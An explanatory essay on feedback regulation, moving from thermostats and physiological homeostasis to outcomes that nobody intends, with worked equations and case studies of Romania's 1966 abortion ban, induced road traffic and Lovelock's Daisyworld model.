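# When a lasting outcome is evidence of regulation that nobody intends

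## What does it mean to say that a lasting outcome is regulated?

A heated room can stay near 20 °C through a cold week, even when people leave the door open and the wind picks up at night. A visitor who knew nothing about the heating could still reason that the cold should have lowered the temperature and that, since it didn't, something in the house is probably correcting it. Physiologists have drawn the same inference about blood and body heat, and social scientists have done so about customs and institutions. This inference is often good, but it depends on conditions that are easy to forget.

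A *regulator* is a distinguishable part of a system that keeps some variable within a narrow range by responding to disturbances. A *disturbance* is an influence that would move the variable if nothing opposed it. Most of the theory comes from control engineering and from cybernetics, which developed in the 1940s as the study of feedback in machines and organisms.

### How a heating loop works

In *Feedback control systems*, a set of lecture notes for engineers, Boyd names the parts of such an arrangement. A sensor measures the quantity to be controlled, here the air temperature. A controller compares the reading with the *set point*, the value towards which the regulator moves that quantity. Something in the regulator itself fixes the set point; on a wall thermostat, it is the position of the dial. An actuator, here the boiler with its radiators, then acts on the room.

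Suppose the wind rises at three in the morning. Heat leaves the room faster than the radiators supply it, and the sensor reading drops to 19.6 °C. The controller subtracts this from 20 °C, gets 0.4 °C, and turns up the boiler. More heat enters the room, so the cooling slows and then stops. When the wind dies down, the room begins to warm, the difference shrinks, and the controller cuts the boiler back. This is *negative feedback*, a causal loop in which a change in a variable sets off effects that reduce the change.

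If an installer reverses one connection in a thermostat, so that a cold room turns the heating down, the same parts form a *self-reinforcing loop*, in which each change sets off effects that enlarge it. In *Design for a Brain*, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby counted six links in the loop of a gas thermostat, from the way its capsule swells with heat to the effect of the flame on the capsule. Even after a designer has settled five of them, the loop's stability still depends on the sixth. Ashby remarked that a thermostat assembled at random has only an even chance of being stable. So although one can identify the regulator as a part, whether it succeeds depends on the whole loop.

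How much of a disturbance gets through depends on how strongly the loop pushes back. In the simplest design, proportional control, the correction is proportional to the deviation that remains. Let *d* be the deviation that the disturbance would cause if nothing opposed it, and *e* the deviation that remains once the room has settled. Let *K* be the *loop gain*, the size of the correction that the loop makes for each unit of remaining deviation. The correction is then *Ke*, and the remaining deviation is the disturbance less the correction:

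*e* = *d* − *Ke*

Collecting the terms in *e* gives (1 + *K*)*e* = *d*, and therefore

*e* = *d* / (1 + *K*)

If the weather would cool the room by 10 °C with the boiler at its usual output, a loop with *K* = 9 lets the room cool by only 1 °C, to 19 °C, because the extra heating there provides 9 °C of warming. The room can't settle at any other temperature. Half a degree below the set point, the extra heating would provide only 4.5 °C of warming and the room would keep cooling, while two degrees below, it would provide 18 °C and the room would warm up. In the same weather, the room would settle 5 °C below the set point with *K* = 1 and 0.1 °C below it with *K* = 99.

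Boyd works through a similar case, in which an electric heater should hold a plate at 150 °F. If the heater's power is fixed in advance, surroundings 5 °F colder than expected leave the plate 5 °F too cold. With feedback at a gain of 10, the plate is 0.45 °F too cold. Feedback also shrinks the error when the plate loses heat more readily than the designer assumed, or when stray heat flows in from elsewhere. The controller needs no information about the cause because it responds to the deviation itself.

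A purely proportional loop never brings the deviation to zero after a lasting disturbance, because without a deviation there would be no correction. Dynamics and Control's *First-order system with proportional control* gives the remaining offset as 1/(*K* + 1) of a change in the set point, regardless of how slowly the heated object responds. Engineers remove the offset by adding an integral term, which accumulates past error. According to the University of Washington's course notes, this term keeps changing the heater power until the average error is zero.

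Raising *K* also shrinks the offset, but Boyd points out that errors in the sensor then disturb the quantity that the loop should steady. The control engineering text from Toronto Metropolitan University adds that high gain brings oscillation, and that a real system becomes unstable or saturates long before the gain gets very large. Saturation means that the actuator has reached its limit. If the boiler can add at most 9 °C, weather worth 15 °C leaves the room 6 °C too cold, even if the formula gives a smaller offset. Ordinary household thermostats do not follow the formula exactly either, because they switch the boiler fully on or off, and the room temperature settles into a small regular swing about the set point.

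With *K* = 9, one tenth of the weather's effect reaches the indoor temperature, and the boiler offsets the other nine tenths. Ashby made the general point that the constancy of some variables may require vigorous activity in others. Someone who watched only the thermometer would think the week had been uneventful, but the gas meter would show higher use on every cold night.

### From Bernard to Ashby

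Physiologists had this idea before they had the engineers' vocabulary for it. In *Leçons sur les phénomènes de la vie*, still in press when he died in 1878, the French physiologist Claude Bernard argued that the tissues of a bird or mammal live in an internal environment, the fluid part of the blood and the lymph, rather than in the outside world. Because this environment stays steady, he held, the animal can carry on in heat or cold. He contrasted this "free" life with that of plants, invertebrates and cold-blooded vertebrates, whose activity rises and falls with the conditions around them.

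Bernard called the steadiness *fixité*. Bechtel and Bich (2024) argue in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* that he meant something looser than the single unvarying value the word suggests. He wrote of "relative constancy" in water and described oxygen as "more or less constant", and he thought a set of mechanisms together kept conditions in the range where tissues can work.

The physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word *homeostasis* for this idea in 1926. He used the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" because the state admits some variation. The word now means the maintenance of a variable within a range by processes that respond when it leaves that range. Cannon's example was blood glucose, which ordinarily varies between 70 and 130 milligrams per decilitre. The liver and muscles store the surplus as glycogen when the level is above that range, and the body turns glycogen back into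 glucose when the level is below it. Serious symptoms appear only if the level falls to about 45, and the kidneys excrete the excess in urine if it rises past 180.

Cannon also stated the inference from the heated room as a rule of method. UCSD's lecture slides *Homeostasis and Cybernetics* reproduce his six postulates about steady states in the body. The first is restricted to open systems made of unstable material and continually subject to disturbing conditions. In such a system, "constancy is in itself evidence that agencies are acting, or ready to act" to maintain it. According to the sixth, when a known factor can push a steady state one way, it is reasonable for researchers to look for automatic control of that factor, or for another factor with the opposite effect.

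One of Cannon's experiments shows why the disturbance matters. He removed the entire sympathetic chain, a large part of the nervous system that governs the internal organs, from animals in his laboratory. They lived for long periods, and he found few abnormalities after death. Under stress, however, they controlled their blood sugar and temperature far less well and responded much more weakly to bleeding. The animals had little need for the chain in quiet conditions, so their survival in the laboratory was weak evidence of whether they still had it.

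Physiologists later took the idea of a set point, a stored target value with which the body compares readings, from the cyberneticists. Bechtel and Bich stress that neither Bernard nor Cannon required one. *A Biological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, criticizes Cannon for this omission, since he described opposing processes but no internally specified goal. Bechtel and Bich's position is stronger, at least as a matter of method, because a physiologist can establish that processes respond to departures from a range long before finding a stored value that guides them. For body temperature, an international commission on thermal physiology concluded in 2001 that an explicit central reference signal does not exist.

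Ashby carried the idea beyond the body. In his pattern for every homeostatic mechanism, a disturbance starts to push a variable outside its limits, and the start of that change activates something that opposes the disturbance. The variable then stays within much narrower limits than it would have without this opposition. The pattern also fits machines, such as the governor on Watt's steam engine, in which spinning weights move apart as the engine speeds up and so close the throttle. It fits a cat that moves closer to a dying fire and further from a blazing one, where part of the feedback loop runs through the room. Ashby even went through a car part by part, treating its roof, springs and brakes as devices that narrow the range of what happens to the passenger's body.

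Counting anything that narrows a range of outcomes as regulation is too broad for some purposes. A driver brakes in response to danger, whereas a roof keeps rain off without responding to anything. Both narrow the range of outcomes, but only the driver corrects departures from it. The narrowing that Ashby made central is therefore a sign of regulation, but it can have other causes.

### Lasting, regulated and intended

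People who explain why something persists often treat three claims as one: that an outcome lasts, that a regulator makes it last, and that someone or something intends it. Here, an agent *intends* an outcome when it represents that outcome and acts in order to bring it about. All three claims are true of the heated room. The temperature lasts, a thermostat holds it, and somebody set the dial to 20 because they wanted 20. Because all three are true at once, the room is a misleading model of persistence in general, though it is a good example of a loop.

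An outcome's lasting is evidence that it is regulated, but the formula shows how this inference can fail. An observer who finds the room within 1 °C of its usual temperature has measured only *e*. An error of 1 °C could be what remains of a 10 °C disturbance under a loop with *K* = 9, or the full effect of a 1 °C disturbance with no loop at all. To tell these cases apart, the observer needs an independent estimate of *d*, for instance from a similar house next door whose boiler runs at a fixed output.

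Even a large gap between *d* and *e* shows only that something opposed the disturbance. It may have been *passive stability*, in which the forces on a thing return it to equilibrium without a separate regulating part, as with a marble in a bowl. For a related reason, Cannon distinguished his new word from "equilibrium", which chemists already used for simple closed systems in which known forces balance.

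Persistence therefore counts in favour of a regulator to the extent that it would have been unlikely without one. Suppose a regulated room stays within a degree of its usual temperature in 90 weeks out of 100, in mild and cold weather alike, while an unregulated room does so in 80 mild weeks out of 100 but only 5 cold weeks out of 100. A steady mild week then multiplies the odds that the room has a regulator by 90/80, or about 1.1, and a steady cold week multiplies them by 90/5, or 18.

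Cannon's confidence was reasonable for blood, because the body constantly takes substances from it and adds waste to it, so it would soon change if nothing renewed it. The same reasoning does not apply to things that nothing is disturbing or that would stay the same anyway. His second postulate is more misleading out of context. It says that a steady state stays steady *because* any tendency to change automatically meets increased resistance. That is not true of steady things in general, such as a stone on a shelf.

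A regulated outcome can also change. In a fever, people shiver and pile on blankets to reach a higher temperature, which their bodies then maintain. The biologist Nicholas Mrosovsky showed in the 1970s that hibernating mammals still regulate their temperature, but at a much lower level. An observer who looked only for a constant value would miss both cases. A better test is to see what happens when something pushes the variable away from its present value.

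The inference from regulated to intended is weaker still, because a regulator can work without anyone representing the outcome. Cells in the pancreas respond to low blood glucose by releasing glucagon, which makes the liver release some of its stored glucose, and neighbouring cells respond to high glucose by releasing insulin, which removes it from the blood. This happened in everyone who lived before physiologists discovered it. *A Biological Perspective on Purpose* describes the process as automatic and free of conscious effort. Yet within two pages it goes from saying that the body seems to "want" a certain level of sugar to concluding that physiological systems are purposeful and goal-directed. Bernard had made this mistake easy by writing that all the vital mechanisms have a single object. In a 1943 paper, some of the cyberneticists defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour under negative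 feedback. That definition may be useful, but it isn't evidence that anything represents the outcome.

Intent does not guarantee regulation either. The designer of Boyd's fixed-power heater chose the power to hold the plate at 150 °F, but the plate was still off by the full 5 °F when the surroundings turned cold, because the heater had no sensor and so could not respond.

Citizendium quotes a passage in which Cannon suspected that the body's methods might offer principles "suggestive for other kinds of organization". In an organization of people, the parts of the loop have their own intentions, so an investigator who finds that their responses hold an outcome steady still has to ask whether any of them is aiming at it.

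## How can people hold in place an outcome that none of them wants?

Two people share an office. One prefers 16 °C and has a portable cooler, while the other prefers 26 °C and has a heater. Each adjusts their machine according to how far the room is from the temperature they want. The room settles at 20 °C and moves by only a degree when the sun comes in. A visitor could reasonably infer that something regulates the temperature, but would be wrong to conclude that somebody wants 20 °C.

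### Two targets for one variable

Let *x* be the temperature in degrees above 16 °C. The owner of the cooler then has a target of *r*₁ = 0, and the owner of the heater has a target of *r*₂ = 10. Let *k*₁ and *k*₂ be the gains of their two loops, measured here as the degrees per hour that each machine adds or removes for every degree of deviation. If the walls lose no heat, the temperature changes at a rate equal to the sum of the two corrections:

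*dx*/*dt* = *k*₁(*r*₁ − *x*) + *k*₂(*r*₂ − *x*)

The change stops when the right-hand side is zero, which means that *k*₁*r*₁ + *k*₂*r*₂ = (*k*₁ + *k*₂)*x*. The room therefore settles at

*x*∗ = (*k*₁*r*₁ + *k*₂*r*₂) / (*k*₁ + *k*₂)

This is an average of the two targets, weighted by the gains. With *k*₁ = 3 and *k*₂ = 2, it is 20/5 = 4 degrees above the cooler's target, or 20 °C. At that temperature, the cooler removes 3 × 4 = 12 degrees an hour and the heater adds 2 × 6 = 12. One degree higher, the cooler would remove 15 and the heater would add only 10, so the room would cool again.

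If the sun now adds 5 degrees an hour, the balance shifts to 25/5 = 5, so the room warms by one degree, to 21 °C. In general, an outside push *p* moves the temperature by *p*/(*k*₁ + *k*₂). The same sun would have moved the room by 1.7 degrees with only the cooler running, and by 2.5 degrees with only the heater. Although the two occupants work against each other, together they resist an outside push better than either could alone.

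Neither occupant's set point is 20 °C. It is the temperature at which their efforts cancel, and it would change if either bought a stronger machine. From outside, though, the pair behaves much like one thermostat set to 20 °C. Perceptual control theory treats behaviour as the control of what an organism perceives. A volume on the theory from IAPCT (2023) has a chapter on "collective control" with a section on the "Giant Virtual Controller".

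If both occupants double their gains, to 6 and 4, the room still settles at 20 °C, because the weights have not changed relative to each other. Each machine now moves 24 degrees of heat an hour instead of 12, and the electricity bill doubles if cost is proportional to effort. In return, the room is steadier: the sun now shifts it by only half a degree. The standing effort on each side is

*k*₁*k*₂(*r*₂ − *r*₁) / (*k*₁ + *k*₂)

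so for given gains the cost is proportional to the distance between the targets.

All this assumes that each machine can always do more. Suppose the cooler can lower the temperature by at most 12 degrees an hour. When the sun comes in, only the heater responds, by easing off, and the room settles at 22.5 °C instead of 21 °C. Lowering the cooler's target, even to 0 °C, would no longer change the temperature. Changes to the heater, however, now have a larger effect. Without the sun, doubling the heater's gain would raise the room to 21.7 °C if the cooler had no limit, but to 23 °C if the cooler were already at full power. A standoff that has lasted for years can therefore shift suddenly when one side runs out of money, staff or stamina, even though nobody's wishes have changed.

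### Policy resistance

The systems analyst Donella Meadows called this pattern policy resistance in *Thinking in Systems* (2008). Several actors watch the same stock, meaning an accumulated quantity such as a population or a supply of housing. Each compares it with their own goal and acts on the difference. When one actor's policy moves the stock away from what the others want, they work harder to move it back. On her account, everyone ends up working hard to keep the system where nobody wants it, and if anyone relaxes, the others move it towards their own goals.

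She added that the effort can ratchet upwards. In the office, if only the owner of the cooler doubles his gain, the room drops to 18.5 °C, which gives him a good reason to do it. The owner of the heater can then restore 20 °C by doubling hers. Both are now putting in twice the effort for the same temperature, and whoever cuts back first will see the room move further from the temperature they want.

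The people involved need not be foolish. Simularch's *Policy Resistance Archetype*, a commentary on the book, explains that Meadows used the term "bounded rationality" for actors who behave sensibly given the information they have, the period they look ahead and the costs they bear. The owner of the heater reads 20 on a thermometer, wants 26 and turns a dial. Her thermometer doesn't show that the cooler is removing all the heat her heater supplies. Somebody would have to add up both electricity bills to see the waste, and in a country or a large organization often nobody has that job.

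When people say that "the system" resists reform, they mean, on this account, that several people are each correcting something they care about. The phrase is useful shorthand, but it is easy to apply to any reform that fails. Some policies fail without any opposing effort because they were too weak to change anything. If policy resistance is the explanation, somebody's effort should rise when the policy begins and fall when it ends. Meadows's most striking example in the book was Romania, where a government imposed a severe policy almost overnight and its successor removed it just as fast.

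### Births in Romania after 1966

Romania legalized abortion in 1957 while keeping modern contraceptives hard to get. Horga, Gerdts and Potts report in *The remarkable story of Romanian women's struggle to manage their fertility* that by the mid-1960s doctors were performing about 1.1 million abortions a year, or 3.9 over the average woman's lifetime. The total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if a given year's birth rates lasted through her life, was 1.9. In October 1966 Nicolae Ceaușescu's government banned most abortions, with exceptions mainly for women over 45, women with at least four children, and cases of rape, incest, congenital defect or danger to the woman's life.

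Ceaușescu aimed to raise the population from 19 million to 25 million, according to a newspaper column written a month after his fall (Meadows, 1990). The state was already offering medals for large families, up to the title of "Heroine Mother" for ten children. In the equation's terms, the medals were meant to raise the families' own target, but they had not worked. The decree instead restricted the means families used to keep to that target.

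Within months the number of registered abortions had fallen to a twentieth of its former level. Fertility nearly doubled, to 3.6 children per woman in 1967–1968. Then it began to fall, although the ban stayed in force. Horga and colleagues give 2.9 for 1970, 2.2 for 1980–1984 and about 2.3 for 1985–1989. By the early 1980s, about four fifths of the increase had disappeared.

Families reduced births through illegal abortions and illegally obtained contraceptives, and many women died from the abortions. Maternal mortality rose from 85 deaths per 100,000 live births in 1965 to 169 in 1989, and unsafe abortion accounted for 147 of those 169. Deaths from all other obstetric causes fell over the same period, so a general decline in medical care cannot explain the rise. When Meadows visited in 1977, her hosts forbade her to discuss Romanian population policy, but she asked a senior obstetrician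 about maternal mortality and he told her it had become very high. She wrote in her column that it tripled, while Horga and colleagues' figures show that it doubled.

These deaths matter in their own right, and they also matter for the diagnosis. Fertility could have fallen after 1968 through timing alone, without anyone correcting anything, because a couple who had a child in 1967 instead of 1971 did not need another in 1971. The rise in abortion deaths, like the gas meter readings in the heated house, is independent evidence of effort. Women were taking dangerous steps to bring births back down.

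The two-target equation fits the end state of the Romanian case. The government wanted many more births, families wanted fewer than they were having, and fertility lay between the two targets for the last decade of the regime. The equation fits the path to that state less well. With fixed gains, a variable in the equation moves smoothly from its old value to its new one without overshooting, whereas Romanian fertility shot up to 3.6 and then came most of the way back.

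The simplest fix is to let the families' gain change. The ban removed their main method, so their gain fell sharply, then recovered as they found other methods. When a constant push *p* acts against a single loop with gain *k*, the deviation is *p*/*k*. The deviation from 1.9 was 1.7 at the peak and 0.3 in the early 1980s. If the pressure towards larger families was the same at both times, and families still wanted 1.9 children, their gain must have risen nearly sixfold. Both assumptions are doubtful, so the calculation only illustrates the mechanism.

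Saying that fertility returned to its old level also overstates the policy's failure, because fertility never fell back to 1.9 while the ban lasted. Our World in Data's *The human cost of unsafe abortions* stresses how long the decline took and concludes that Ceaușescu's plan to boost population growth worked. Meadows had written that the birth rate was nearly back within ten years, which is hard to reconcile with a fertility rate of 2.2 as late as the early 1980s. The decree added a large number of people to the population in its first years, and the later fall in the birth rate could not remove them.

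The new government repealed the ban within days of the regime's fall in December 1989, which provides a further test. Fertility fell from 2.2 in 1989 to 1.8 in 1990 and 1.4 in 1993–1994, while maternal mortality halved within a year, to 84. The immediate drop in fertility suggests that the ban had been holding it at least 0.4 above what families would have chosen. The later decline is harder to interpret, since the collapse of the old economy may have changed how many children people wanted.

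Romanian families then changed their methods almost completely. As modern contraception spread, the abortion rate fell from 163.6 per 1,000 women in 1990 to 10.1 in 2010, but fertility settled at 1.3 children per woman. Horga and colleagues conclude that better access to contraception had reduced the need for abortion but had not lowered fertility. When people switch methods and the result barely changes, they are probably adjusting what they do to reach that result. This is probably the best evidence in the Romanian record that families had a target of their own, although it comes from a period when the government was no longer pushing for more births.

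### Why new roads fill up

In Romania each side knew it had an opponent. But when a highway department tries to reduce congestion, millions of people undo much of its work without opposing the department or even thinking about it. In 1962 the economist Anthony Downs proposed that after an urban expressway is widened, traffic grows until peak-hour congestion is as bad as before.

People decide whether to make a trip mainly by how long it will take. A new lane makes driving faster, so some trips that were not worth the delay become worthwhile. People make them, haulage firms send more trucks, and the road slows down again. Traffic stops growing when the delay is just long enough to put off the next driver. Nobody wants the congestion, and no driver has a target for the whole city's traffic. Each one only decides whether a trip is worth making. The resulting congestion is a settling point, a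 value at which opposing flows happen to balance, and no part of the system stores a target or compares traffic with one.

Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, measured how much of the new road capacity new traffic takes up. They used federal data on interstate highways in 228 US metropolitan areas for 1983, 1993 and 2003 to estimate an elasticity, the percentage by which vehicle-kilometres rise when lane-kilometres rise by one per cent. An elasticity of 0 would mean that new lanes attract no extra traffic to the network, while an elasticity of 1 would mean that traffic grows in proportion to lane-kilometres, so each lane is as full as before.

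The effect of roads on traffic is hard to measure because traffic also influences where governments build roads. They may build where cities are growing, which would make the effect look larger than it is, or build to support cities in decline, which would make it look smaller. Duranton and Turner therefore estimated the elasticity in several ways. They got 0.86 when they compared cities with one another, adjusting for population and geography, and 1.00 when they compared changes within cities from one decade to the next.

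For their preferred estimate, they used three historical influences on the location of highways that could not have responded to modern traffic: a 1947 plan for the interstate system, the railway lines of 1898 and the routes of exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850. Highways often follow these old routes. Using only the part of the road network that these maps predict, they obtained an elasticity of 1.03, with a standard error of 0.11, so the data are compatible with values from about 0.8 to 1.25. The expedition routes alone gave 0.75, so the result depends somewhat on which map is used.

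Duranton and Turner also tested two consequences. If other drivers fill any space that opens up, moving some drivers onto buses should leave total traffic unchanged. The estimated effect of buses was small, with no consistent sign. If each city has a natural level of traffic per lane, traffic in cities above that level should drift back toward it. In comparisons between cities, those with busier lanes did see slower traffic growth, but only by enough to close between a tenth and a fifth of the gap in a decade. Random fluctuation can produce a similar pattern, though they checked for measurement error in the 1990s data and did not find that it explained theirs.

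The extra traffic came from many separate decisions. Trucks account for an estimated 19 to 29 per cent of it, more driving by households for 9 to 39 per cent, people moving to the city for 5 to 21 per cent, and drivers switching from other roads for at most 10 per cent. The list may be incomplete, because the upper ends of these ranges add up to nearly all the new traffic but the lower ends add up to only a third.

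An elasticity can be converted into a loop gain. If traffic did not respond at all, a one per cent increase in road space would cut traffic per lane by about one per cent. With an elasticity of *ρ*, a fraction 1 − *ρ* of that relief remains. In the heating formula, a fraction 1/(1 + *K*) of a disturbance remains, where *K* is the gain, so an elasticity of 0.86 corresponds to a gain of about 6. An elasticity of exactly 1 would require an infinite gain.

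This is close to an objection that the economist Alex Anas raises in *Downs's Law Revisited* (2025). He accepts that new roads bring more travel but argues that they still reduce congestion. If a new road left delays exactly as they were, existing drivers would have no reason to drive more. Some of the relief has to remain to attract the extra trips, like the offset in a proportional heating loop. He also objects to using traffic per lane as a measure of congestion, because it doesn't measure the delay that drivers suffer.

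*Who Drives the Fundamental Law of Road Congestion?* (Amedi 2026), a Bank of Israel discussion paper, offers a way to reconcile this argument with the estimates. In its model, some people are undecided about owning a car. When a new road makes driving quicker, these people buy cars until delays return to the level at which owning one is barely worthwhile. This resembles the integral term in a heating controller, but only until everyone who might want a car has one. After that, the only response left is for owners to drive more, and the model gives an elasticity below 1.

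Amedi's data on Israeli households support the mechanism. Extra road capacity did not affect car use in rural areas but increased it greatly in cities, possibly with an elasticity above 1 in the densest centres. Most of the increase came from young families on low to middle incomes buying a second car, while people who already had cars drove only moderately more. Amedi expects the elasticity in US cities to be below 1 by now, because vehicles per 1,000 people rose from 658 in 1983 to 913 in 2023, but he does not estimate it.

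Other checks have given mixed results. In Amedi's review, studies of Japanese, Chinese and European cities found results similar to Duranton and Turner's, but a study of Dutch highway widenings found that traffic grew by less than capacity. A reanalysis of the American data also found an average near 1, but with large differences between cities. Induced traffic uses up much of the capacity that a new urban road adds. Whether it uses up all of it depends on the place, and probably on how many people there still don't have a car.

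### Letting go or agreeing on a target

Meadows proposed two ways out of policy resistance. An actor can stop pushing, so the others have nothing to push against, or the actors can find a shared target. She contrasted both with the usual reaction of trying to overpower the other side. The equation gives these results for the office, with effort again in degrees per hour.

| Change | Room settles at | Effort on each side | Shift when the sun adds 5 degrees an hour |
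|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 °C | 12 | 1.0 °C |
| Heater's gain rises from 2 to 27 | 25 °C | 27 | 0.2 °C |
| Heater's owner stops | 16 °C | 0 | 1.7 °C |
| Both halve their gains | 20 °C | 6 | 2.0 °C |
| Both accept 22 °C | 22 °C | 0 | 1.0 °C |

Overpowering the other side works only while the money lasts. Even then, no finite gain brings the room all the way to the target, and the room returns to the other side's target as soon as the effort stops. Letting go ends the spending at once, but the side that lets go loses everything it had gained. Romania in 1990 looks much like this row of the table: fertility fell towards what families wanted, and maternal deaths halved. Simularch gives the 1933 repeal of Prohibition in the United States as another case, since much of the smuggling and organized crime that the authorities had been fighting existed because of the ban.

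If both sides cut back in the same proportion, say by half, the outcome is no worse for either and each saves half its costs. Meadows thought this required a great deal of trust, and the equation supports this view. If only the heater's owner halves her gain, the room falls to 18.5 °C, so each side does better by promising to cut back and then not cutting back. A joint reduction also leaves the room more exposed to the sun.

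When both loops share a target, they stop working against each other and still protect against outside disturbances, because both now push the same way. Even partial agreement helps. If the distance between the targets shrinks from 10 degrees to 4, the effort on each side falls from 12 to 4.8. But the equation treats the targets as given, and changing them is the hard part. Meadows's example was Sweden, which was also worried about its birth rate in the 1930s. Simularch describes how the state shifted its focus from the number of births to helping families have the children they already wanted, through child allowances, subsidized housing and parental leave. The Swedish birth rate did not soar. Sweden avoided a standoff largely because the government changed its own target. That is a real solution, but it doesn't give a government the births it originally asked for.

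Neither remedy works well for traffic, because drivers have no target level of congestion that a highway department could negotiate over. If the elasticity is close to 1, the department can stop building and save the money, but the roads will stay about as full. Duranton and Turner conclude that charging drivers to use congested roads is the main remaining option. A driver who has to pay will give up a marginal trip at a shorter delay than one who drives free, so a charge makes the loop balance at a shorter delay.

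## Can regulation arise where nothing has an aim?

Drivers on a widened road have no target for congestion, but each wants to get somewhere without wasting time. Their example therefore leaves open whether regulation always depends on somebody's aims, even if those aims are for something else. In 1981 the British scientist James Lovelock devised an imaginary planet where nothing has an aim. Its only inhabitants are daisies, yet they keep its temperature fairly steady while its sun grows much brighter.

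Lovelock invented the Daisyworld model to defend the Gaia hypothesis, his proposal that life and its surroundings together keep the Earth habitable. Early critics thought such regulation would require foresight or planning by the organisms. *Daisyworld* (2008), a review of the model by Wood, Ackland and colleagues, recounts that he meant it to show that physical feedback was enough.

### The planet and its equations

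*Biological homeostasis of the global environment* (Watson and Lovelock, 1983) describes a cloudless planet with almost no greenhouse effect. Its two kinds of daisy differ in *albedo*, the fraction of sunlight a surface reflects. Black daisies have an albedo of 0.25, bare ground 0.5 and white daisies 0.75, so black patches absorb more sunlight than bare ground and white patches absorb less.

Let *B* and *W* be the fractions of the planet that black and white daisies cover, and let *x* = 1 − *B* − *W* be the fraction that is still bare. The black daisies spread and die according to an equation from population ecology:

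*dB*/*dt* = *B*(*xβ* − *γ*)

The white daisies follow the same equation with *W* in place of *B*. Here *γ* is the death rate, 0.3 per unit of time, and *β* is the growth rate, which the factor *x* reduces as the ground fills up. The growth rate depends only on *θ*, the temperature in °C at the spot where the daisies stand:

*β* = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − *θ*)²

Growth is fastest at 22.5 °C and stops at 5 °C and 40 °C. The albedo of the whole planet is the average over its surfaces:

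*A* = 0.5*x* + 0.25*B* + 0.75*W*

The planet's mean temperature *T* is the one at which it radiates as much energy as it absorbs:

*σ*(*T* + 273)⁴ = *SL*(1 − *A*)

In this equation *σ* is the physical constant that links temperature to radiation, *S* is 917 watts per square metre, and *L* is the brightness of the sun relative to that value. Finally, a patch with albedo *a* is warmer than the planet's mean if it is darker than the planet as a whole, and cooler if it is paler. In the simplified form that Watson and Lovelock used for their graphs,

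*θ* = *T* + 20(*A* − *a*)

A smaller factor than 20 would mean that heat spreads more evenly between patches.

When neither population is growing or shrinking, *xβ* equals *γ* for both, so both have the same growth rate. Black patches are always 10 °C warmer than white ones, so the two can grow equally fast only if their temperatures are equally far above and below the peak, at 27.5 °C and 17.5 °C. As long as both kinds survive, their patches return to these two temperatures however bright the sun is.

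### What happens when the sun brightens

At one level of solar brightness, black and white daisies each cover 34 per cent of the planet and the mean temperature is 22.5 °C. If the sun then brightens by 5 per cent, the planet warms by 3.6 °C, to 26.1 °C, before the daisies respond. Black patches are then at 31.1 °C and white ones at 21.1 °C. The growth rate of the black daisies drops from 0.92 to 0.76, while that of the white daisies rises from 0.92 to 0.99. Black daisies die faster than they spread, so their area starts to shrink by about 5 per cent per unit of time, while the white area starts to grow by about 2.5 per cent. The planet becomes paler, absorbs less sunlight and cools.

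The change stops when the patches are back at 27.5 °C and 17.5 °C. White daisies then cover 39 per cent of the planet and black daisies 28 per cent. The mean temperature is just under 22 °C, about half a degree cooler than before the sun brightened.

A proportional heating loop could not do this, because it leaves a lasting offset. The daisies act more like the integral term in a heating controller, because their areas keep changing until growth matches death. But they exactly restore the temperature of the patches, not the planet's mean. Black patches are further above the mean on a paler planet, so the mean has to fall for them to stay at 27.5 °C.

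Lenton and Lovelock (2001), in *Daisyworld revisited*, measured the range of this regulation by raising *L* slowly from 0.5 to 1.7. Daisies lived from *L* = 0.68 to *L* = 1.50. Over that range a bare planet would have warmed by 60 °C, whereas Daisyworld's temperature stayed within an 11 °C band. Between about 0.72 and 1.28 the mean temperature fell as the sun brightened, from roughly 26 °C to 19 °C by the equations above. *Maximisation Principles and Daisyworld* points out that the daisies only moderate the temperature and do not keep it at the optimum for growth, although people often describe Daisyworld as holding the temperature that suits its daisies best.

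The regulation also has limits. Above *L* = 1.28 no black daisies remain for white ones to replace, so the planet warms again, and at 1.50 the white daisies die out. Dimming the sun slightly does not bring them back, because the bare planet is too hot for white daisies to establish themselves until *L* falls to 1.16. At any *L* between 1.16 and 1.50, the planet is therefore stable both with daisies and without them.

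Whether the planet can recover from a sudden loss of daisies depends on the conditions. When Lenton and Lovelock killed half of the daisies at moderate brightness, nearly two thirds of the resulting temperature change disappeared within about two generations. At a brightness of *L* = 1.35, the same cull ended all life on the planet. An observer would have had little warning of this from the temperature just before the cull.

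### Which part is the regulator?

The two daisy populations together are the regulator. In Boyd's terms for heating, the growth of each patch acts as a sensor and the area each kind of daisy covers acts as an actuator. No controller compares a reading with a set point. Watson and Lovelock remark that the daisies restore their local temperatures although "no physically real reference temperature exists within the system".

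The number 22.5 in the equations is the temperature at which an individual daisy grows fastest. It is not a set point for the planet, because no daisy responds to the planet's mean temperature. That mean is a settling point, like the congestion on a widened road.

The daisies' regulation is more than the passive stability of the marble in its bowl. A bare planet is passively stable because it radiates more when it is warm, and so returns to equilibrium after a brief shock. But its equilibrium temperature rises with every increase in sunlight. Watson and Lovelock tested what the daisies add by giving them the same albedo as the ground. These grey daisies grew and died like the others, but the temperature was exactly that of the bare planet. In Lenton and Lovelock's runs, grey daisies lived only from *L* = 0.74 to 1.11. So the regulation comes from the changing areas of dark and pale daisies,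 and it disappears when their colour no longer affects the planet's temperature.

One colour of daisy is enough to regulate the planet's temperature, as Arthur (2026) notes in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*. He calls the original two-colour arrangement *rein control* because the colours pull the temperature in opposite directions, like a pair of reins. With only black daisies, the planet warms past the temperature at which they grow best. Further warming then reduces their numbers, which cools the planet.

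Watson and Lovelock even reversed the effect of the black daisies by supposing that white clouds form over the warm air above them, so that both kinds of daisy cooled the planet. The white daisies died out because the black ones were warmer and grew better in the cold, but the black daisies regulated the temperature by themselves. They could do this because daisy growth peaks at a certain temperature and slows on either side of it. Whichever way life pushes the temperature, it eventually reaches a range where more daisies mean slower growth, and there the feedback is negative.

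Daisyworld also interests theorists of regulation in general. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as a candidate for a regulator that contains a model of what it regulates. We can explain how Daisyworld's feedback loop works without settling whether it contains such a model.

### Why natural selection seemed to rule it out

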